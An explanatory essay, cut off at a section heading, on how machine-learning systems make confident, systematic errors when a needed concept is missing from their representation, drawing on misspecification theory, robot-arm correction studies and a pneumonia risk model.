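# How learned systems make confident errors when a needed concept is missing from their representation

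## What it means for a concept to be missing

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body because she wants it to stay farther away. The arm measures only its distance to the table, not its distance to people. Because the push also changed its distance to the table, the arm learns to move closer to the table.

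Errors like this one occur across machine learning, in which programs learn from examples or feedback instead of following hand-written rules. A learned system can describe its inputs only with the features it has. When a task depends on something those features don't capture, the system still gives an answer based on what it can describe. That answer is often wrong in the same way each time, and it often has a high confidence score. Statisticians have studied the general problem, which they call misspecification, since the 1960s.

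In many learned systems, an encoder first turns the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a representation. This is an internal description, usually a list of numbers, that every later step depends on. A feature is one measurable aspect of the input that the representation records. Engineers may choose the features by hand, or a neural network may learn them during training. A concept is a distinction that matters to the task, such as "near a person". A single feature may represent a concept, or several may do so together.

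The later steps turn the representation into an output. In these steps, the learner chooses among hypotheses, which are candidate rules or explanations. Its hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses it can consider. Training compares them with examples and keeps the one that fits best. Bayesian learning keeps them all, gives each a probability, and raises the probability of those that predicted the examples well. Neither can reach a hypothesis outside the space, and if the truth lies outside, the space is misspecified. A missing concept is one that the task needs but the system cannot express.

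### Where a concept can go missing

The simplest case is a quantity that nobody measured. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI models understand industrial machines, uses recordings from two kinds of robot arm. The UR3 reports the force and torque at its tool. The KUKA KR10 has no force sensor, so its recordings contain no direct reading of how hard the tool presses on anything, and more training on them will not supply one. The remedy is to add another instrument, and the team mounted a motion sensor on the gripper to recover some feedback from the tool.

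A concept can also be missing because the encoder discards it after a sensor has recorded it. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, an audit of software that guesses a drone's intentions from video, give a minimal mathematical example. Suppose M is some state of the world, such as the speed at which a drone approaches (positive) or recedes (negative), and the encoder keeps only M². Speeds of +3 and −3 both become 9, so the size of the speed is kept but its direction is lost. Su and Zhang prove that if M follows a standard bell curve, no later step can estimate M with a smaller average squared error than always answering zero. Retraining the later steps therefore doesn't help, and the encoder itself has to be changed.

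A representation can also contain a concept that the later steps ignore. In another of Su and Zhang's constructions, the representation contains M and an unrelated number Z, and the classifier answers by the sign of Z alone. M can be read off the representation, but changing it never changes the answer. Such a concept is not strictly missing, although the system's behaviour can look the same from the outside. The distinction matters for fixing the error, because here it may be enough to retrain the last step.

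Researchers usually try to tell these two situations apart with a probe, a small model trained to read a given quantity from another model's representation. If the probe succeeds, the quantity is there. Failure is harder to interpret, because the representation may lack the quantity, the probe may be too weak, or the sample may be too small. Su and Zhang ran into the last problem. Their best result for the drone's approach speed was a correlation of 0.08, but their design could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the result doesn't show whether the speed was in the representation.

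A learner can have adequate input and an adequate representation and still err because its hypothesis space leaves out the right hypothesis. For example, a learner that records every flip of a coin correctly still cannot conclude that the coin is fair if fairness is not among the hypotheses it can consider. Enlarging the space can help, but Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, caution that even complex models are not guaranteed to cover every possibility, and that rebuilding the space whenever new data arrive risks overfitting it to the latest observations.

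Lastly, a system may have no way to output the right answer. *FactoryBench* tests two forecasting models, which take a series of sensor readings and predict later values. These models can only output numbers, so they can attempt only the three of the benchmark's 21 question types that ask for a forecast. They cannot answer the other 18, which include ranking options and writing out the root cause of a fault, whatever their representations contain. Labels impose the same limit. If a training set has no category for some object, every picture of that object has to go under another label. The fix is to relabel the data, add a category, or at least add an answer that means "none of these", because better features would not help.

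### Why the error is regular

If two inputs differ only in the missing concept, the system represents them identically and gives them the same answer. Inputs that differ slightly in other ways usually get similar answers too, because the system applies the one rule it learned in training to every input. A missing concept therefore causes systematic errors rather than random ones.

Which rule training settles on is also fairly predictable. Imagine two forecasters who give probabilities for the same long run of events. One knows the true probabilities, and the other works from some hypothesis. On average the second forecaster will be more surprised by what happens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average amount of that extra surprise per observation, where the surprise at an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave it. In symbols, with p for the truth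 and q for the hypothesis,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. The nearest fit is the hypothesis in a misspecified space with the smallest divergence from the truth.

Ordinary training tends toward the available hypothesis nearest the truth, even when no one sets that as the goal. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the hypothesis under which the observed data were most probable. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a lecture from an introductory statistics course, explains why this leads to the nearest hypothesis. As data accumulate, the average log-probability that a hypothesis assigns to the observations approaches a fixed number minus the hypothesis's divergence from the truth. The fixed number depends only on the truth, so in the long run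 the hypothesis with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest divergence.

Fortunati, Gini and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models*, work through a case that shows what happens when a model has no place for part of the truth. The data come from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², but the analyst assumes that the mean is zero and estimates only the variance. The nearest fit then has variance σ² + μ². For example, suppose a kitchen scale reads 3 grams too heavy on average, and its readings vary around that average with a variance of 4. An analyst who has no concept of a constant offset will estimate the variance as 13. Random variation is the only kind of error in the model, so the square of the offset is added to the true variance.

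The robot arm did something similar when it credited the table with a push that was about a person.

### Why the error can be confident

Confidence here means the probability or score that a system gives its own answer. It is relative only to the alternatives the system can represent.

Someone flips a fair coin 100 times and gets 50 heads. A learner watching the flips can consider only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or with probability 0.7, and it starts with no preference between them. The observed sequence has probability 0.4^50 × 0.6^50 = 0.24^50 under the first hypothesis and 0.7^50 × 0.3^50 = 0.21^50 under the second. Both probabilities are tiny, but Bayesian learning uses only their ratio, (0.24/0.21)^50, which is about 794 to 1. The learner therefore ends up more than 99.8% sure that the coin favours tails, even though the coin is fair and both hypotheses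 are false.

The odds follow from the divergences. Measured with natural logarithms, the divergence from the fair coin is 0.0204 for the 0.4 hypothesis and 0.0872 for the 0.7 hypothesis. The gap is 0.0668 per flip, or 6.68 over a hundred flips, and 6.68 is the natural logarithm of 794, so the odds are about 794 to 1 in favour of 0.4. More flips increase the odds without making the 0.4 hypothesis any closer to the truth. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, they are roughly 10^29 to 1. The odds only compare the two hypotheses with each other. Checking the 0.4 hypothesis against the data would be enough to reject it, since a 0.4 coin should give about 400 heads in 1,000 flips, with a standard deviation (the typical scatter) of about 15, and 500 is more than six standard deviations away.

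If we add the fair coin as a third hypothesis and give all three equal starting probabilities, the same 100 flips leave the 0.4 hypothesis with a probability of about 11% and the fair coin with about 88%.

The coin learner's mistakes are also systematic. The two hypotheses fit equally well when the share of heads is about 55.3%, so given enough flips the learner will take every coin below that point for a 0.4 coin and every coin above it for a 0.7 coin. Tracking uncertainty does not help because, as Bobu and colleagues point out for robots, such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. An image classifier's percentages have the same limitation, because they have to add up to 100 over the labels on its list.

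In the example above, one false hypothesis was nearer to the truth than the other. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives a Bernoulli example in which the two are equally far from it. The coin is again fair, but the learner allows only 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads in 100 flips, the learner favours 0.8 by 4^10, or about a million to one. After 45 heads, it favours 0.2 by the same margin. More than a third of all runs of 100 fair flips have at least 55 heads or at least 55 tails, so two such learners could watch the same coin on different days and become almost certain of opposite conclusions.

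More data will not settle the matter. In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, Autzen (2017) considers two equally false hypotheses about a fair coin. One is that the probability of heads is above some value greater than one half, and the other is the mirror image, that it is below a value equally far under one half. Autzen proves that as flips accumulate, the probability of one hypothesis goes to 1 and that of the other to 0, and that either is equally likely to be the one that goes to 1. Autzen argues that a good method should end up undecided between them. The usual Bayesian reply is to give every possibility some probability, so that the truth is never excluded. Autzen answers that researchers can seldom list the true model in advance, which seems right for anything more complicated than a coin.

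Autzen finds Bayesian inference much more benign when one false hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others, because probability then concentrates on that hypothesis. The learner that chose 0.4 over 0.7 is an example, but its choice does little to help somebody who needs to know whether the coin is fair, since neither hypothesis represents a fair coin.

### What the theorems guarantee

The general result on Bayesian learning goes back to Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). The posterior distribution is the set of probabilities that a learner holds after seeing the data. When the model is correct, the posterior narrows to the true value as data accumulate. Berk showed that, even without assuming a correct model, the posterior still becomes confined under certain conditions to the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler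 divergence, among those the learner gave some probability at the start.

If the set contains more than one member, the posterior need not converge within it, and Berk gives an example in which it never does. The fair coin with two equally distant rival hypotheses behaves this way, with probability concentrating on one side or the other. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does concentrate on a single point. Exponential models, which include the bell curve and the coin, meet these conditions under mild assumptions.

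For maximum likelihood, Fortunati and colleagues trace the parallel result to Peter Huber in 1967 and Halbert White in 1982. Five years after Huber's proof, Hirotugu Akaike pointed out that the estimate ends up at the nearest fit, meaning the point of smallest divergence. White developed the theory in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica*, volume 50, issue 1, 1982). The version that Fortunati and colleagues give assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source and that the model is smooth enough for the calculus used in the proof. The most important further conditions are that there is a single nearest fit, away from the edge of the permitted range, and that the average log-likelihood curves downward from it in every direction. The estimate then converges to the nearest fit with probability one, and its remaining scatter follows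 a bell curve that narrows as the sample grows.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that the posterior also gathers near the points of smallest divergence in richer hypothesis spaces. The speed depends on how complex the space is and how much initial probability lies close to those points. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by examples that starting with some probability near the nearest fit is not enough. The 2014 paper *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* reports simulations in which half of the data points were trivially easy to predict and the model had no way to represent this. The average squared error of standard Bayesian predictions was about three times that of the best available hypothesis until around the hundredth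 observation. The paper also cites an earlier classification result in which most of the probability stays on bad hypotheses forever, though which bad ones keeps changing.

The simplest version of the theory does not cover modern neural networks. Most of them are trained by a form of maximum likelihood, but swapping two of a network's internal units leaves its behaviour unchanged, so the best setting of its parameters is never unique. Training may also stop well short of the best fit. "Nearest fit" is therefore a good guide to the goal of training a network, but the theorems do not guarantee that training reaches it.

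Even where the theorems hold in full, "nearest" means nearest on average over the data. A hypothesis can be the nearest fit and still be badly wrong about some rare kind of input, because rare inputs add little to the average. The theorems give no assurance about out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source or are of a different kind than the training data, because the divergence was never measured on them.

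### Noise, scarce data and misleading cues

Three other failures can look like a missing concept when only the system's behavior is visible. People usually rely on after-the-fact explanations to tell the four apart. The system, an analysis tool or people produce these accounts of a decision after the system has made it.

If an analyst weighs the same bag of flour a hundred times, the scale's random errors nearly cancel, but the 3-gram offset remains. A learner without the right concept may treat its errors as noise, as the analyst did with the offset. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their detection method for robots has this limit. When a person wants something outside the hypothesis space, the robot may still explain a single correction fairly well and treat the remainder as slight noise in the person's movements. This happens more often when the space is richer. The problem shows only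 after much more input, when no single hypothesis can explain all the corrections together.

More data fixes a shortage of data on a known concept, but it doesn't fix a missing concept. In the variance example of Fortunati and colleagues, the average squared error of an estimate from M readings is (2σ⁴ + 4σ²μ²)/M + μ⁴. Only the first term shrinks as M grows. With 10,000 readings from the kitchen scale, the estimate varies by about 0.13 around 13, although the true variance is 4. An engineer who mistakes this error for a shortage of data will collect more readings, and the estimate will settle closer to 13.

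The two problems can overlap early on, because misspecification also slows learning. Suppose the learner that allows only 0.2 and 0.8 sees flips of a coin whose probability of heads is 0.6. It will eventually favor 0.8, the closer hypothesis. After 50 flips, however, there is still roughly a one in ten chance that it does not yet favor 0.8, which would almost never happen with a true 0.8 coin.

A misleading cue, or shortcut, is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. A system may rely on one even when its representation contains the proper feature, like the classifier that had M available but used Z. The direct test is to change the concept, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, and a probe can read the concept from the representation, the system has the concept but isn't using it. Training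 on new examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer may then be enough to correct the error, but it would not help an encoder that cannot detect changes in the concept.

In practice, it is often unclear whether a system lacks a concept or has it and ignores it. Su and Zhang audited AeroIntent, a benchmark for recognising a drone's intent. Its published score is 71.56% on a measure that balances performance across the classes. They trained their own classifiers on its data. One that saw the drone's appearance scored 0.66, and one that saw only the path of the box around it scored 0.41. The results were consistent with classifiers recognising which pre-programmed flight they were watching, helped by static details of the picture, and gave no sign that they judged whether the drone was approaching. The classifiers may have taken a shortcut and ignored the approach speed, or they may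 never have had it in usable form. The audit could not establish which, because the direct visual trace of the approach, a tiny change in the drone's apparent size, was below the noise level of the 16-frame clips, and the probes were too insensitive to find a weak signal in the representation.

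## A robot arm with no notion of distance to people

The drone audit could not establish whether its classifiers lacked a concept or ignored it. The robot arm is an easier case because engineers wrote its features by hand, so anyone can read the list. Bobu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used a seven-joint JACO arm that took a cup from a person and put it on a table. The researchers assumed the software had perfect information about the positions of people and objects, and its route planner avoided collisions with the person. But no feature measured how much room the arm left her, so the arm could not learn that she wanted more. The concept was missing from the representation even though the software could have computed it from the input.

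### How a push changes the arm's goal

The arm chooses its path by cost. At each point along a possible path, the software computes its features, such as the height of the hand above the table and the tilt of the cup, and it adds up each feature over the whole path. The cost is a weighted sum of these totals,

cost = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …,

where Φ₁ is the total for the first feature and θ₁ is its weight. The planner looks for the path with the lowest cost. A higher weight on table distance therefore makes the arm travel lower.

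The weights start as a guess, and pushes revise them. When a person pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and compares the bent path with the original one. It then applies this rule:

new weights = old weights − α × (feature totals of the bent path − feature totals of the original path).

The step size α sets how much the arm learns from one push. The update rests on the assumption that people push towards what they prefer, so if a push lowers a feature's value, the person probably wants less of that feature and its weight should increase.

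Suppose the weights are 0.5 for table distance and 0.3 for cup tilt, and the step size is 2. The arm comes too close to a woman at the table, and she pushes it away. Her push moves the hand 30 cm farther from her, but it is slightly crooked and also lowers the hand by 10 cm. If we count only one point on the path for simplicity, table distance changes by −0.10 metres and tilt does not change. The new weight on table distance is 0.5 − 2 × (−0.10) = 0.7, and the weight on tilt stays at 0.3. The calculation does not include the 30 cm. For the rest of the task, the arm travels lower, and nothing in its objective keeps it away from her. If she pushes again in the same way, the weight on table distance rises to 0.9.

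Behind the rule is a model of how people push. It treats the person as "noisily rational", which means that she usually picks pushes that give a good path for little effort, but not always. In symbols, the probability of a push u is proportional to

exp(−β(cost of the bent path + λ|u|²)),

where |u|² is the squared size of the push, λ sets how much effort matters, and β sets how consistently the person makes this trade-off. With β at zero, her pushes would be random. Earlier systems fixed β in advance, so they took every push as evidence about the weights on their list. Bobu and colleagues instead estimated β afresh for each push, and used a low value as a sign that the push was about something else.

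### Spotting a push that makes no sense

If the woman had wanted the arm to be lower, she could simply have pressed down on it. A hard sideways shove is a wasteful way to lower an arm. A push is suspicious, then, if a much easier push would have produced the same change in the features the robot knows about. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²)).

Here u is the push the person made and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The vertical bars denote the size of a push, so |u|² is the sum of the squares of its components, and k is the number of components. The estimate β̂ (read "beta hat") is large if the person wasted little effort and small if she wasted a lot.

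Suppose a push has two components, sideways and down, so k = 2, and only the downward part changes the distance to the table. A push of 3 sideways and 1 down has a squared size of 9 + 1 = 10. The easiest push with the same effect on table distance is 0 sideways and 1 down, which has a squared size of 1. The difference is 9, so the estimate is 2 / (2 × 9), or about 0.11. For a push of 0.2 sideways and 1 down, the squared sizes are 1.04 and 1. The difference is 0.04, so the estimate is 2 / (2 × 0.04) = 25.

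The formula is a maximum-likelihood estimate. The probability of the observed push, as a function of β, is approximately proportional to β^(k/2) × exp(−β(|u|² − |u*|²)). As β increases, the first factor grows and the second shrinks, faster for a more wasteful push. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives k/(2β) = |u|² − |u*|², which rearranges to the formula above.

The raw score depends on a push's force as well as its direction. A push of 0.3 sideways and 0.1 down points the same way as the first example but is ten times weaker, and it scores about 11 instead of 0.11. A score therefore means little until it is compared with scores from real pushes. Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes for which they knew what each person was trying to correct. They fitted one curve to the scores for known features and another to the scores for unknown ones. The software uses these curves, and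 assumes even starting odds, to calculate the probability that a new push concerns a feature on its list.

The arm then uses that probability to compute a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the learning step. The arm learns as before if the factor is 1 and doesn't change its weights if the factor is 0. With a factor of 0.1, the woman's crooked push would raise the weight on table distance from 0.5 to 0.52 instead of 0.7.

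### What happened when people pushed the arm

The first experiment tested the score without any learning. The researchers asked twelve people to push the arm once per run as it carried a cup along a fixed path. Each push was meant to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person's body or the angle of the cup. The researchers then scored the recordings several times, each time as though the arm represented a different set of features. The same push away from the body could therefore count as relevant in one analysis and irrelevant in another.

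Relevant pushes scored significantly higher (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if relevance had no effect on the scores. Irrelevant pushes scored close to zero on average, while relevant pushes varied widely because some people push more efficiently than others. This is good evidence that the score carries information, but the test compares averages and doesn't show how often the arm would misjudge a single push. In the recordings, pushes about an unknown feature also changed the known features considerably. The crooked push in the example is therefore realistic, and an arm that learns from every push will regularly learn unintended lessons.

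In the second experiment, the arm learned as participants pushed it. Ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. In a two-by-two design, the arm either learned fully from every push or scaled its learning by the estimate, and the feature that needed correcting was either on its list or not. The arm carried the cup too high above the table in two of the four tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. Distance to the person, the concept in the paper's opening example, was included in the recorded pushes but not in this live test.

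The main measure was regret, the gap between the feature values of the ideal path and those of the path the arm took. When the feature was missing, regret was significantly lower with the new method (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991), so the method's caution caused no detectable increase in regret. In the 2020 extension of the work, Bobu and colleagues also report how far the weights travelled during learning, which indicates how much the arm was swinging back and forth. When the feature was missing, the weights travelled significantly less under the new method (p = 0.0025).

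In the questionnaires, participants reported significantly less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections, with the new method (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the arm significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted or at understanding what they wanted. Both results are expected, because an arm that disregards a push it cannot interpret avoids a new mistake but does not fix the old one.

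### When a wrong explanation fits well

In 2020 Bobu and colleagues extended the method from pushes to demonstrations, in which a person moves the arm by hand through the whole task. The software's three features were efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It assigned a probability to each pairing of 19 combinations of weights with nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

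Twelve people demonstrated how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their bodies. Distance from the body was again not on the list. The method worked in the first version of the task. It spread its probability almost evenly over the 19 combinations and put most of it on the lowest values of β, indicating that nothing on the list explained the demonstration.

The researchers then changed where the person started, and some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. From one such demonstration, the software inferred with high confidence that the person wanted the cup kept away from the laptop. This is the same kind of error as the one about the table, and the detector did not flag it because the false explanation fitted the demonstration so well. Other participants took the shortest way around their own bodies and ignored the laptop, and the software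 correctly assigned their demonstrations low confidence. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, confidence fell again, although avoiding the laptop still ranked slightly ahead of the other explanations.

Bobu and colleagues point out that an arm in this position may still do the task acceptably, since avoiding the laptop also keeps the cup away from the person. But this is only true while the laptop and the person stay where they are. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the same weights could send the cup towards the person.

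The most serious limit, according to the paper, is that the more features a robot has, the more inputs it can explain away. Suppose the arm gains a feature for distance to a laptop, and only the sideways part of the push of 3 sideways and 1 down changes it. The software scores each feature separately, because people often change several by accident. For the laptop feature, the easiest equivalent push is 3 sideways and 0 down, with a squared size of 9, so the score is 2 / (2 × 1) = 1, nine times the score for the table. If the software scored both features together, the score would have no upper limit, because no easier push could reproduce both changes. The software would then interpret the woman's push for more room as a perfectly efficient request about a laptop.

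The detector can also raise a false alarm about a concept the arm does have. Most people who were asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but under the software's formula the ideal path drops to the table at once and then slides along just above it. A single natural demonstration therefore scored poorly, and the software did not settle clearly on the right weights until it had all twelve demonstrations. The features were adequate, but the formula did not match how people move. The authors acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a wrong list of features from a wrong model of human behaviour, that it needs hand calibration with labelled pushes, and that they tried it only on simple movements with a few features.

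### Teaching the arm a new feature

To give the woman more room, the arm needs a feature for distance to people. One option is to drop its list of features and have a neural network learn a goal directly from raw positions, using demonstrations of the whole task. This is called deep inverse reinforcement learning, "inverse" because it infers the goal from good behaviour. But a handful of demonstrations fits many different goals, and the network may learn one that fails in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

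Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, had people teach the feature separately. If β̂ falls below a threshold, the arm prompts the user for "feature traces". To demonstrate distance to a person, the user places the arm's hand right next to herself, guides it away until she is comfortable, and repeats this from other directions and heights. She never has to express her preference as a number. The software assumes only that the feature's value starts high and falls to a low value by the end of each trace, with some allowance for mistakes.

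A short trace provides a lot of information because each point should have a higher value than every later one. Traces in the experiments averaged 39 points, and a trace of that length gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs that treat the starting points as about equal to each other and the end points likewise. A small neural network then learns a function of the raw positions that fits these orderings.

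The software adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then reprocesses the push that its earlier features did not account for. This time it changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, which is now the new one. If the woman's push lowered that feature's value by 0.2, a step size of 2 would raise its weight from 0 to 0.4, and the software would no longer treat the accidental 10 cm drop as a request about the table.

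Distance to a person was one of the features the researchers tested. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the longer journal version, give its target formula as

max{0.3 − √((y/3)² + x²), 0},

where y is the distance in front of the person and x the distance to her side, both in metres. Dividing y by 3 stretches the protected zone, so that it reaches 90 cm in front of her but only 30 cm to either side. A hand 30 cm in front of her scores 0.2, and a hand 30 cm to her side scores 0.

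The researchers ran three tasks on the physical arm, each with a different feature missing, and compared their method, which learns from traces, with deep inverse reinforcement learning. In one task, the arm's representation included the table and the angle of the cup but not distance to the person. Across the three tasks, their method learned goals closer to the true ones for every amount of data (p < 0.0001), even though the other method had more data points to learn from. The arm also planned better paths with these goals (p = 0.0001).

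Bobu and colleagues also tested whether people who didn't know the algorithm could teach it. Because of the pandemic, the 12 participants used a mouse to drag a simulated arm, giving ten traces for each feature. The features learned from their traces were much closer to the experts' features than to random ones. The team then used these features to learn complete goals, which were still more accurate than the goals the rival method had learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001).

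These results make a good case for teaching features separately, with some reservations. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone annoyed with a robot may not know which feature it lacks, or how to demonstrate one as vague as comfort. Networks that received both positions and orientations also learned accidental correlations between them, so the researchers trained on one or the other. When Bobu and colleagues later had people teach every feature from scratch, the method usually beat its rival, but the results were less clear with features taught by novices in simulation.

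### Missing, or badly learned?

A low score can also occur when the arm has a suitable feature that it learned in one arrangement of the room and that fails in another. If the laptop always stood in the same place during training, a network meant to learn "near the laptop" may have learned "near the middle of the table" instead. If the laptop then moves, the arm's features won't account for a push away from it, just as if the laptop feature had never existed. A robot that learns a new feature after every low score will collect near-duplicates, which create more chances for accidental correlations.

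*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to tell whether the right feature is missing or belongs to an object that has moved. The software records which object has moved since training, and how far. It then shifts both the original path and the path bent by the person's push back by that amount, to where they would have been if the object had never moved. It recomputes the known features on the shifted paths and scores how well each explains the push. If one feature now scores high, it belongs to the object that moved, and the software moves the feature along with the object. If every feature still scores low, the right one is missing, and the software prompts the person to teach it to the arm.

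In one example, a laptop has moved and a vase has not. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position. Both features are zero there before and after the push, so neither can explain it. On the shifted paths, the laptop feature falls from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature stays at zero. The easiest push that would leave the vase feature unchanged is no push at all, so the real push looks entirely wasted and the vase feature scores low. The easiest push that would produce the laptop feature's drop is the real one, so the laptop feature scores high. The software moves the laptop feature to the new position and then adjusts its weight using the same push.

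The same test would help with people, who move around far more than laptops. An arm that had learned to keep its distance from someone in one chair could apply that feature to another chair without being taught again. But the evidence so far is a demonstration on a simulated arm with two objects and two features. Lourenço and colleagues assume that each push is about one feature at a time, and someone has to tune the threshold between a high and a low score. The method also doesn't cover a feature that was wrong from the start because of too little training data, since shifting it would only move the error to another part of the table.

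### Letting a language model name the feature

More recent methods use a language model to guess what the person cares about. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a description of the task, the robot's current path, a person's demonstration and the list of known features. They asked it to name one more feature that would explain the difference between the two paths, and then to write code to compute that feature. The software then refitted the feature weights and repeated the process if the new path was still too far from the demonstration.

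Peng and colleagues scored each result from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. In simple grid worlds the method reached 0.99 or 1.00. On a simulated JACO arm with the laptop feature missing, it scored 0.90 when the arm had a new destination and 0.93 when the laptop had moved. For distance to a person, it scored only 0.66 and 0.53. A simpler baseline, in which the model guessed both features and weights from the task description without seeing a demonstration, scored 0.67 and 0.53. Random paths scored 0.38 in both tests. Peng and colleagues describe their method as consistently ahead on the arm tasks, but for this feature it did no better than the baseline. The prompt listed only two objects, the person and the laptop, and gave the coordinates of both, so the difficulty was hardly that the model had too many objects to choose from.

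To decide when to stop, the software compared paths using the true list of features, including the one it was supposed to discover. A real robot would not have this list. A feature written as code can also use only quantities the robot already records. If the robot did not record the person's position, the model could name the right concept but not compute it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that asks the person about features it is uncertain how to handle. The method measures how much each feature varies across several demonstrations. If the cup is always upright, the person evidently cares about that. If its distance from the laptop varies a lot, either she doesn't care or she was too busy with the cup to pay attention, and the robot can't tell which from the demonstrations. A language model estimates which features people are likely to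 care about in the task, so that the robot doesn't ask about irrelevant ones. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations with that in mind.

In simulation and with a physical Franka arm, these targeted questions recovered people's goals significantly better than random questions or collecting more demonstrations. They can identify a feature that a person neglected to demonstrate, but only if it is already on a list of candidates, as Merker and colleagues assume. An arm whose list omits distance to people would never ask about it.

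In the most recent of these methods, the person says what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, introduces FLEX, which passes a sentence such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" to GPT-4o. The language model first checks whether the existing features cover the complaint and adds one if they don't. It then checks whether a feature should be broader, for instance distance to all electronics instead of just the laptop. Finally, it removes features that no longer matter. The last two steps are meant to prevent a long list of narrow features, which would again allow false explanations that happen to fit.

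They tested FLEX in seven grid-world scenarios, again scored from 0 to 1, against other methods, including Peng and colleagues' 2024 method. When the only problem was a missing feature, FLEX and the 2024 method both scored 1.00. When the feature also had to be broadened and an irrelevant one removed, FLEX scored 0.99 and the 2024 method 0.69. A single open-ended request to GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list gave scores that varied from 0.64 to 0.99 across scenarios. On a simulated Franka arm, FLEX learned the right goal after one or two corrections and kept it through a series of five, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated.

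Twelve people then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX above the older method for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047). They watched the arm in simulation because some of the other methods made it move erratically. Separately, the researchers combined the participants' sentences with demonstrations experts had recorded on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended goals.

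The three arm tasks involved keeping coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from things that burn, and a bowling ball away from things that break. None was about distance to a person. Almost everyone shares these preferences, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that the language model's common sense breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX also uses a sentence only to decide which features matter, so if someone asks the arm to stay even further away, FLEX ignores the "even further" and needs demonstrations to learn how much distance she wants. Feature traces don't rely on common sense, since the person shows the arm directly what she means, but they require about ten guided movements instead of one sentence.

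## Hospital models that lacked a clinical distinction

A doctor reading a risk score has much less evidence of an error than the woman who could see the robot arm move the wrong way and push it again. The score may agree well with the hospital's own records even when it is wrong. Two medical models show how this can happen. One predicted deaths from pneumonia without any information about the care patients received. The other was trained to detect collapsed lungs using labels that didn't distinguish treated patients from untreated ones.

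### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up one weight per feature. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

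The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors believe the opposite, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. The models' inputs included asthma but not the treatment, so the models learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma.

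If a hospital had used such a model to decide whom to admit, it might have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had made them appear low-risk. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed this danger. The asthma patients in the test would also have gone to intensive care and tended to survive, so the rule would have made the model's predictions more accurate.

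Whether the model is wrong depends on its use. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and asthma does predict survival under that care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without it, and the model cannot represent the difference between the two situations.

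### How a missing variable changes an effect

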